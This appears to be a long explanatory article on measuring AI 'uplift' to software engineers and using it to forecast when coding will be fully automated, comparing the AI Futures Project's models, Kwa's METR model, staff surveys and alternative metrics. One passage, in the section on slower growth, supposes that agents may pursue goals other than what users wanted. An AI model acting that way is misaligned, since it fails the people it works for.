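| 1 | 25% | 1.33x | 26.3% | 1.36x |
| 10 | 50% | 2x | 52.5% | 2.1x |
| 100 | 75% | 4x | 78.8% | 4.7x |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10x | 94.5% | 18x |
| 10,000 | 96.4% | 28x | all tasks | no limit |

The 105% curve passes 100%, which is full automation, when the ordinary curve is at about 95%. The ordinary curve never reaches 100%. Until uplift is well above 2x, the two curves are too close to distinguish with any existing measurement, so the choice between them rests on the argument that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The exact figure of 105% has even less support, and Kwa calls it "somewhat arbitrary".

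### How the model combines human and AI labor

In the full model, uplift stays finite even when AI can do every task, because AI labor is limited by computing power. The labor on each task is human labor plus AI labor, which is the computing power assigned to the task multiplied by the AI's efficiency at it. That efficiency is zero until the AI is capable enough to do the task. It then starts somewhat above human speed and improves as effective compute grows. The model divides people and computing power between tasks in the most productive way.

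It then combines the tasks with a CES function in which ρ is −2, so the elasticity of substitution σ is one third. Extra work on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage of work on another. If AI labor on the automated tasks were unlimited, this would give

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)^1.5

If AI did three quarters of the tasks, uplift would be 8x instead of the 4x that Amdahl's law gives. Even slight substitution between tasks makes a large difference once AI can do much more of the automated work than people used to do.

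With ρ below zero, total output is zero if any appreciable share of tasks gets no labor. AI alone therefore produces nothing in this model until it can do essentially every task, so the Automated Coder can't arrive before then. By that time AI has become very efficient at the tasks it learned early, and people can spend all their time on the tasks where it is weakest. Humans and AI together then produce many times what humans produce alone (32 times as much with median parameter values).

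The 32x is an output of the model. The AI Futures Project calibrates the module with three quantities: present-day uplift, the distribution of task difficulties (including whether a long tail of tasks stays out of AI's reach long after AI can do most of them), and the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives. Earlier versions set that level from METR's time horizons. In the uplift-based version, the forecasters instead specify how fast uplift − 1 is growing today, then read the capability level from the calibrated model.

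### Why the simpler model uses about 20x

The AI Futures Project also has a simple model with three parameters: present uplift, its doubling time and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo sets the last at 20x. He and his colleagues expect the true figure to be a little below 32x because the full model ignores AI's ability to do coding tasks less efficiently than humans.

The 90% example shows why allowing slow but successful work lowers the uplift at the replacement point. The AI there takes ten times as long as a person on the hard part but still finishes jobs, and it reaches the replacement point at an uplift of 11x. The full model doesn't allow for such work, so an AI reaches that point only when it can do the hard tasks at human speed or better, and it keeps improving at everything else in the meantime.

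In the formula 1 ÷ (1 − f) + 1, an uplift of 20x corresponds to f = 94.7% and 32x to f = 96.8%. The two estimates therefore differ by only about two percentage points in the share of work that AI does with almost no human effort. Nobody could choose between them by inspecting a list of coding tasks, because a small disagreement over what counts as automated would account for the whole difference.

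The 32x may also measure a different kind of uplift from the present-day estimate of 2x. The module adds up labor, so it naturally produces a parallel uplift, equivalent to having more engineers. The model then converts this to a serial uplift by taking roughly the square root. If the 32x is a parallel figure, the serial uplift at the Automated Coder is only about 5.7x. But the 2x draws partly on Anthropic's survey, whose respondents may have been thinking of how much faster they worked, which is closer to serial uplift. A forecast that starts from a serial figure and ends at a parallel one would put the milestone too far away.

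### Kwa's model without full automation

In February 2026, Kwa proposed an alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equations are

rate of improvement in S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = logistic function of v × (log(C × S) − log E)

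S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is human labor and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. The parameter v sets how quickly the automated share rises with capability, and β sets how much harder further improvements become. α and ζ are the returns to labor and computing power, respectively.

The term L ÷ (1 − f) represents the workforce after uplift. The same number of people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, which in effect multiplies the workforce by 1 ÷ (1 − f). In January 2026, Kwa estimated f at 0.25 to 0.5, which implies an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

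| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Coding, with research judgment modelled separately | All AI research and development |
| Highest automated share | Above 100%, so AI reaches every coding task | Approaches 100% |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight (ρ = −2) | None |
| Speed of AI on automated tasks | Somewhat above human, then rising | Never a bottleneck |
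| Source of capability growth in the original versions | METR's time horizons | Direct estimates of algorithmic progress |

In Kwa's model, some tasks always need a person, so AI alone never produces anything and the Automated Coder in the strict sense never arrives. Kwa instead forecasts the date of 99% automation, when uplift is 100x. That is higher than the uplift the AI Futures Project associates with replacing all coders.

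Kwa chose these conservative assumptions to test whether AI could transform research without full automation. In most of his simulations it did, and research output rose by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Much of that increase comes from growth in computing power. The last few percent of automation raise uplift much more than they raise the pace of research. Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so an uplift of 100x would by itself speed up research by a factor of only 1.6 to 5.

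The model's results depended most on how fast the automated share rises and how quickly improvements get harder. Kwa wanted to avoid time horizons because one assumption about whether their growth accelerates could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder by two decades. He argued that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower ranges.

### The exchange with the AI Futures Model's authors

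In an online discussion of Kwa's note, an AI Futures Model author doubted this and thought Kwa's model was implausibly confident about when 99% automation would arrive. The two later agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026, though they may have differed on how likely that was.

Kwa defended his view with a calculation. He took uplift at the start of 2026 to be 1.6x, which he believed was the AI Futures Model's median, and assumed it was at most 1.25x a year earlier. In his model, those figures mean that AI's share of the work rose from at most 20% to 37.5%, and that uplift − 1 grew by a factor of at least 2.4. If the curve kept that slope, AI would do 95% of the work when its time horizon reached 14 years. The AI Futures author's median time horizon for the Automated Coder was 125 years. Kwa therefore thought the longest forecasts were unlikely if AI was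 already helping noticeably in 2026 and had hardly helped before 2025.

The author replied that there was very little evidence about present uplift or its trend, and that nobody knew whether a logistic curve was the right shape. The author also corrected the 1.6x estimate, which was out of date, to 1.8x. With that figure, uplift − 1 grew by a factor of 3.2 over the year instead of 2.4. A correction of 0.2 in one estimate raised the calculated growth by a third, which supports the author's doubts about precision. The correction would also have strengthened Kwa's case against long forecasts.

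Kwa accepted that uncertainty remained, but he thought the important unknown was whether later automation will be as easy as the early automation people can already observe. Studies of present uplift can't settle that, because AI hasn't reached the hardest tasks.

### Where the ratio stops being informative

Even a correct theory of uplift near replacement would need measurements, which become harder to obtain as uplift rises. In late 2025, METR's trials were already losing the people and tasks with the highest expected uplift. Old records of people working without AI are one substitute. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using METR's time-horizon tasks, for which METR has human completion times. But the post also notes that AI can now do these tasks alone, so they provide little evidence about people working with AI, and that the tasks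 no longer reflect the work that matters. It predicts that such comparisons will be of little use for models after 2027.

Uplift can also rise because engineers lose practice at working without AI. If a job takes 1 hour with AI, and the time it takes by hand goes from 10 hours to 20, uplift doubles from 10x to 20x although nobody gets more done. A forecaster who extrapolated that rise would mistake lost skill for better AI.

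Some work done with AI has no realistic no-AI version to compare it with. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the changes made by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. As more days exceed 24 hours of estimated work, uplift is increasingly measured against a no-AI project that nobody would have attempted.

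Finally, output per person stops being meaningful when few people remain. Suppose AI alone produces 99 units of work at a company and each engineer adds 1. With 100 engineers, output is 199 and uplift is about 2x. With 10, output is 109 and uplift is 10.9x. With one, output is 100 and uplift is 100x. Going from 100 engineers to one therefore makes uplift about 50 times as high, even though output falls by about half.

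Software work as a whole was nowhere near full replacement in early 2026. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that US coder employment had kept growing in recent years, although growth had slowed sharply since ChatGPT's introduction. An AI company could reach full replacement much earlier than the rest of the economy because it has the newest models first.

### What could replace it

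The gain from keeping humans is the measure that most directly complements uplift. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes measuring it by comparing people who work with AI against AI working alone, and calls the difference the "cyborg gap". Nobody has to give up AI, so the experiment avoids the problem that is undermining uplift trials. The measure also becomes more informative near full replacement. In the 90% example, the gain from keeping humans falls from 11x to 1.1x while uplift rises past 100x. Its weakness is that the result depends on who is tested, because people differ greatly in ability. AI might have made an average engineer redundant while the best engineers still add a great deal.

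The gap can't show when AI alone overtakes humans alone, which is the threshold that defines the Automated Coder. The expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) proposed in July, is more suitable for that. It is the budget at which humans and AI agents, working separately and spending the same amount, make equal progress on a problem. Agents currently do better with small budgets and humans with large ones, so a longer horizon means more capable agents. Because the horizon is measured in money rather than hours, it can include the cost of experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs.

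METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to cut training time by 1%. It then spent more than $10,000 on agent runs and estimated the agents' horizons at between $0 and $3,000. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. But $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of only about 1.2%, so these agents were far from replacing the contributors.

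The horizon would also become undefined near full replacement, because humans would never catch up if agents kept making faster progress at every budget. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions, including the "parity" milestone proposed by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Losing the measure would then be evidence of the automation that forecasters are waiting for, whereas uplift may not visibly change at that point. The horizon's main limitation is that it can be measured only on problems with a clear score and fairly steady progress, and much of a software engineer's work has neither.

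Tests on real jobs could cover some of what such contests leave out. One task in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* was to rebuild a research paper's interactive web page from the paper and the page's documentation. The reader who objected to the AI Futures Project's use of uplift suggested recording how much coding experience the staff had at small companies that have shipped successful software. Growth in the number of such companies without any coders would be direct evidence that AI is planning and building software for people who can't do it themselves.

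Forecasters who mainly want the rate of improvement can compare each model with the one before it, as METR did when it measured a 1.8x speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates the cost at about $10,000 per new model, for 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI, and perhaps ten times that for experts. Multiplying the results across generations would give a long-run trend, and nobody would have to work without AI. The trend would probably be too steep, because AI companies train each new model on the kinds of tasks that engineers currently do. Engineers also stop doing tasks once AI handles them, and the post gives the example of basic web-page components, which engineers built by hand before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

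After replacement, the speed of AI working alone matters more than the speed of people using it. In a survey of metrics for model ability, METR (2026) describes one way to track this, by fixing a target score and recording how much an agent has to spend to reach it. This figure exists only for agents that can reach the target, so it is a poor guide as replacement approaches but a good one afterward. For the people who remain, *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests measuring how much value one more hour of human labor adds. In the 90% example, an extra hour finishes one job both before and after AI overtakes the staff, so human labor could remain valuable for some time after the Automated Coder arrives.

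## Extrapolating uplift to date the full automation of coding

Forecasters can turn uplift into a date if they know its present value, how fast it is growing and what it will be when the Automated Coder arrives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast from August, call an extrapolation from these three numbers the best simple model of when that will happen. Its inputs are:

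- u₀, coding uplift today
- d, the time that uplift − 1 takes to double
- u₁, coding uplift when the Automated Coder arrives

The model assumes that d stays constant. It tracks uplift − 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If uplift itself doubled every 5 months and stood at 2x today, it would have been 1x five months ago and 0.5x ten months ago, when AI would have been halving people's productivity. With an exponential trend in uplift − 1, AI's effect instead shrinks towards zero as you go back in time. This trend also fits the idea that AI's share of coding follows an S-shaped curve, at least until the share gets close to 100%.

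To reach u₁, the quantity uplift − 1 has to grow by a factor of (u₁ − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1), so

waiting time = d × log₂((u₁ − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift − 1, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder. Uplift − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

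| Input changed | Waiting time | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (2x, 5 months, 20x) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder is 10x | 16 months | December 2027 |
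| Uplift at the Automated Coder is 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The waiting time is proportional to d, but u₀ and u₁ affect it only through a logarithm. Halving u₀ − 1 or doubling u₁ − 1 adds one doubling time to the wait. Whether the Automated Coder corresponds to 20x or 32x therefore matters little. Present uplift matters more, because some credible estimates are very close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower result from METR's late-2025 trial, as roughly a lower bound, and using that figure would delay the date by almost two years.

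The forecasters' overall predictions also draw on other methods and on judgement, and they differ a lot.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland thinks uplift is doubling more slowly than every 5 months. If that were his only disagreement with Kokotajlo's inputs, his median of January 2030 would imply a doubling time of about 9.6 months. Under the same assumption, Halstead's median would imply about 6.8 months. All three forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would delay full automation.

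### Serial or parallel uplift

The model works only if all three inputs refer to the same kind of uplift. In the August update, the AI Futures Project defines coding uplift as the speedup that AI gives software engineers. This suggests serial uplift, although the definition doesn't use the word "serial". A reader of the project's blog also mentions a "serial coding uplift" timeline on the model's website.

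The group's earlier estimate also suggests that the August figures are more naturally read as serial uplift. The group estimated a parallel uplift of 1.8x at the start of 2026, which the model's square-root rule converts to a serial uplift of 1.34x. Going from 1.34x to 2x between January and mid-August implies a doubling time of about 5 months, the same as Kokotajlo's. If the 2x were also parallel, going from 1.8x to 2x would imply a doubling time of about 23 months. However, the forecasters may have changed their minds about the level of uplift.

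If the 20x uplift for the Automated Coder is a parallel figure, it equals a serial uplift of only 4.5x. Reaching it from a serial uplift of 2x would then take 9 months instead of 21.

### Where the doubling time comes from

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, which gave a median uplift of 1.25x for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and a geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift − 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. Over 7 months, that is a doubling time of about 2 months.

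Lifland and colleagues considered this too fast because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, scoring above the long-term trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They wanted to use the surveys only to show how uplift depends on capability, so they replaced the model's release date with the date on which the trend would have reached its score. This raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months, so 3.6 doublings would have taken about 12.5 months on trend.

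The correction makes sense if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. METR's later investigation suggests it was part of a faster trend, since Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, 12.5 months of progress at the earlier rate would take 6.6 months, close to the 7 months that passed. This finding removes most of the reason for the correction, though the forecasters could not have known about it in August.

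Kokotajlo chose 5 months, longer than either figure, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Other evidence gives a wide range. The last column shows how long uplift would take to grow from 2x to 20x at each rate.

| Evidence | Change in uplift | Doubling time of uplift − 1 | From 2x to 20x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.25x to 4x | 2.0 months | 8 months |
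| Same, corrected for Mythos Preview | 1.25x to 4x | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Anthropic staff, November 2025 to April 2026 | 2x to 4x | 3.2 months | 13 months |
| Anthropic staff, April to October 2026 | 4x to 12x | 3.2 months | 14 months |
| Greenblatt's estimates, January to early April 2026 | 1.4x to 1.6x | about 5 months | 22 months |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | 6.9 months | 29 months |
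| METR's survey, expected change to March 2027 | 2x to 2.5x | 20.5 months | 87 months |

METR's respondents mostly worked outside the leading AI companies and didn't have those companies' newest models, so slower growth in their uplift doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's figures. The change they expected by March 2027 also reflects how people make predictions more than how AI will progress, since few people extrapolate exponentially when asked for a number.

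The 1.25x that starts the Anthropic series is especially fragile because it is the median of six answers and is so close to 1 that small changes in it greatly change the growth rate. Anthropic used the geometric mean for Mythos Preview, and the geometric mean of these six answers is 1.35x. Using the geometric mean for both dates lengthens the doubling time from 2.0 months to 2.3, or from 3.5 to 4.0 with the correction.

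### Whether a constant survey bias cancels out

AI Futures Project forecasters accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown significantly. Whether they are right depends on the form of the bias.

| Assumed bias | True uplift, September 2025 | True uplift, April 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
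| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
| Staff report double the true uplift − 1 | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Staff report 1.2 times the true uplift | 1.04x | 3.33x | 1.2 months |
| Staff report 1.5 times the true uplift | 0.83x | 2.67x | undefined |
| Accurate at first, 4x reported for a true 1.75x later | 1.25x | 1.75x | 4.4 months |

If staff always report twice their true gain, uplift − 1 is twice its true value on both dates, so the error cancels from the estimated doubling time. The starting level is still too high, so a forecaster who takes it from the same survey will predict full automation one doubling time too early.

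If staff instead overstate uplift itself by a constant factor, the bias doesn't cancel. Dividing both answers by 1.2 leaves almost no gain in September 2025, so the true gain must have grown faster than the surveys suggest. Dividing by 1.5, roughly the size of the error in METR's early-2025 trial, puts the September 2025 figure below 1x, so the gain starts out negative and has no doubling time.

So a constant bias of this kind would make the true doubling time shorter. A bias that grew, for instance because people counted more new tasks, would be a bigger problem for a forecast of early automation. The 1.75x in the last row is Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for research engineering in April 2026. If he was right and the first survey was accurate, the doubling time is 4.4 months, or about 8 months with the Mythos Preview correction.

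### Using uplift in the full model

The three-parameter model treats progress as steady, while the full AI Futures Model simulates how AI capability rises over time. The full model uses present uplift and its doubling time only to set the capability level required for an Automated Coder, and the simulation then gives the date when AI reaches that level.

The group's August figures put the Epoch Capabilities Index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, a 5-month doubling time for uplift − 1 means that it doubles with every 6.25 points, so going from 2x to 20x uplift takes about 27 points. If the index rose twice as fast, the same increase would take less than 11 months.

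The full model also lets growth speed up, both because AI accelerates research and because uplift rises more steeply as AI approaches full automation. According to the website figures that the reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted, Kokotajlo gives the uplift method a weight of 49.9%. In those figures, the method's median date for the Automated Coder is October 2027, and the middle 80% of its range runs from November 2026 to May 2031. The median is seven months earlier than the simple model's date with Kokotajlo's median inputs.

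### Comparison with time horizons and revenue

Seven months is a small difference compared with those that arise when forecasters extrapolate time horizons. According to Kwa's research note for METR, the assumption about whether time horizon growth accelerates could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With one forecaster's settings, a purely exponential trend gave 2035. The best argument for preferring uplift is that forecasters don't have to extrapolate it nearly as far, so the shape of the curve matters less, although they are unsure of uplift's present value.

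The third method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the capabilities index, then guesses what revenue would accompany an Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 index points. The forecasters expect this growth to slow and use a median rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

Revenue is much easier to observe than uplift but less closely connected to coding. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog added that wider adoption and generous financing could raise revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition could hold it down even if capability rose rapidly. The AI Futures Project gives revenue less weight than uplift because it is less clear what level of revenue an Automated Coder would imply.

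Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without first calculating the results, and he became slightly more confident after seeing that the dates agreed.

The agreement between the three dates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The methods share one simulation of how fast capability grows and differ only in how much capability they require. If the simulation is too slow or too fast, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The same people also chose all the inputs, and AI Futures Project forecasters say they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

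A fourth method compares real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. If real progress is 75% as fast as in the scenario, the same progress takes 1.75 ÷ 0.75, or 2.33 years, and full automation would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this.

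Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagree despite having the same evidence. In the LessWrong comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that their predictions had not converged even as the predicted dates approached. The forecasters agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and one said it was causing them increasing angst.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Lifland puts his overall forecast later than the model's output because models tend to omit things that delay progress. He did the same with the group's previous model, forecasting the superhuman coder for 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data could slow progress more than the model allows for.

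Halstead worries about a bottleneck in what he calls "epistemics and alignment". An agent may have the technical skill for a task but still misjudge what it knows, or pursue something other than what the user wanted. Uplift already reflects these problems, but if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, they will increasingly limit uplift, and the past trend will overstate future growth. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

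OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% by October. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI calls the uplift "jagged" and says humans remain a core part of its research.

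Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts are much too fast because real work is messier than benchmarks. The argument uses OpenAI's figures, in which the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict.

This is a serious problem for forecasts that use time horizons, but it is less clearly evidence against the uplift trend. The S-shaped curve behind that trend implies that the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows exponentially. The ratio of successes to failures is a rough proxy for that ratio. For OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the success-to-failure ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, a doubling time of 4.6 months. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the doubling time was 3.8 months. Both are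 slightly shorter than Kokotajlo's 5 months. The comparison is rough, because a success rate on tasks of one length isn't the share of all coding that AI can do, and failed attempts take up people's time.

Answers from OpenAI's researchers also imply less present uplift than those from Anthropic's. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, parallel uplift is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67x, and serial uplift is about 1.3x. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, which also corresponds to a serial uplift of about 1.3x under Greenblatt's formula for research speed.

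The two answers agree closely, though both are based on hypothetical trades. They cover a researcher's whole job, so uplift on coding alone should be higher, but they are still far below the 12x in Anthropic's polls from the same month.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

An exponential trend in uplift − 1 leaves out AI's effect on its own development, which the full model includes. This effect would make each doubling take less time than the last.

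Progress in research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, could also bring the date forward. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of this skill, though the tests covered only tasks with checkable answers. The uplift trend doesn't measure research taste, but he reasons that if AI is closer to human judgement than forecasters thought, it is probably closer to human-level coding too.

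### How earlier uplift forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* predicted much more uplift for early 2026 than its authors later estimated. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures overall were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raised to 75%. Uplift was far behind the rest, at about 17% of the prediction. By August the overall estimate was 70–90%, and uplift still lagged. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much uplift there was when the scenario began.

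The AI Futures Project had already published a new model in December 2025 that predicted full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than its previous model. Much of the change came from the group's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding completely.

The dates then became earlier again, closer to the original scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because newer models had longer time horizons and the trend looked steeper. In the LessWrong comments on the update, the forecasters named uplift studies as the most notable alternative to METR's time horizons, if a solid trend became available. Four months later they gave uplift the most weight, but they drew the trend from staff surveys because trials had not produced one.

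METR's report in November showed that the revised August model had predicted too little acceleration for late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the report to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. By this measure, actual progress was 5 months ahead of *AI 2027*.

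Greenblatt had also expected less, and thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. *AI 2027* overestimated uplift in early 2026, and forecasters who had corrected for that underestimated AI's effect by the end of the year. The first error was about labor and the second about the pace of progress, but they give little reason to think any group can predict uplift accurately even a year ahead.

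### Forecasts after METR's November report

The November update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

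| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

Of these methods, extrapolating self-reported uplift is the closest to the August method, and it now gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think an exponential trend may be too conservative, though the self-reports may be too high. The same method would put the Automated Coder earlier than mid-2028, because coding is only part of what a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do.

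Working backwards from METR's findings with Greenblatt's formula gives an average serial uplift of about 3.8x for Anthropic's researchers over the past year. If that were also their coding uplift in November, the three-parameter model would put the Automated Coder about 14 months away, in January 2028, with a 5-month doubling time, or in the late summer of 2027 with a 3.5-month doubling time.

The February 2027 date needs more caution. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulations that showed a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026. Very few did, and those may have combined unusual assumptions. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than in most of the surviving simulations. They looked for reasons why the August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

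Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are now treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also thinks forecasters should have moved months earlier, since the AI companies had already been describing the acceleration. For example, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.
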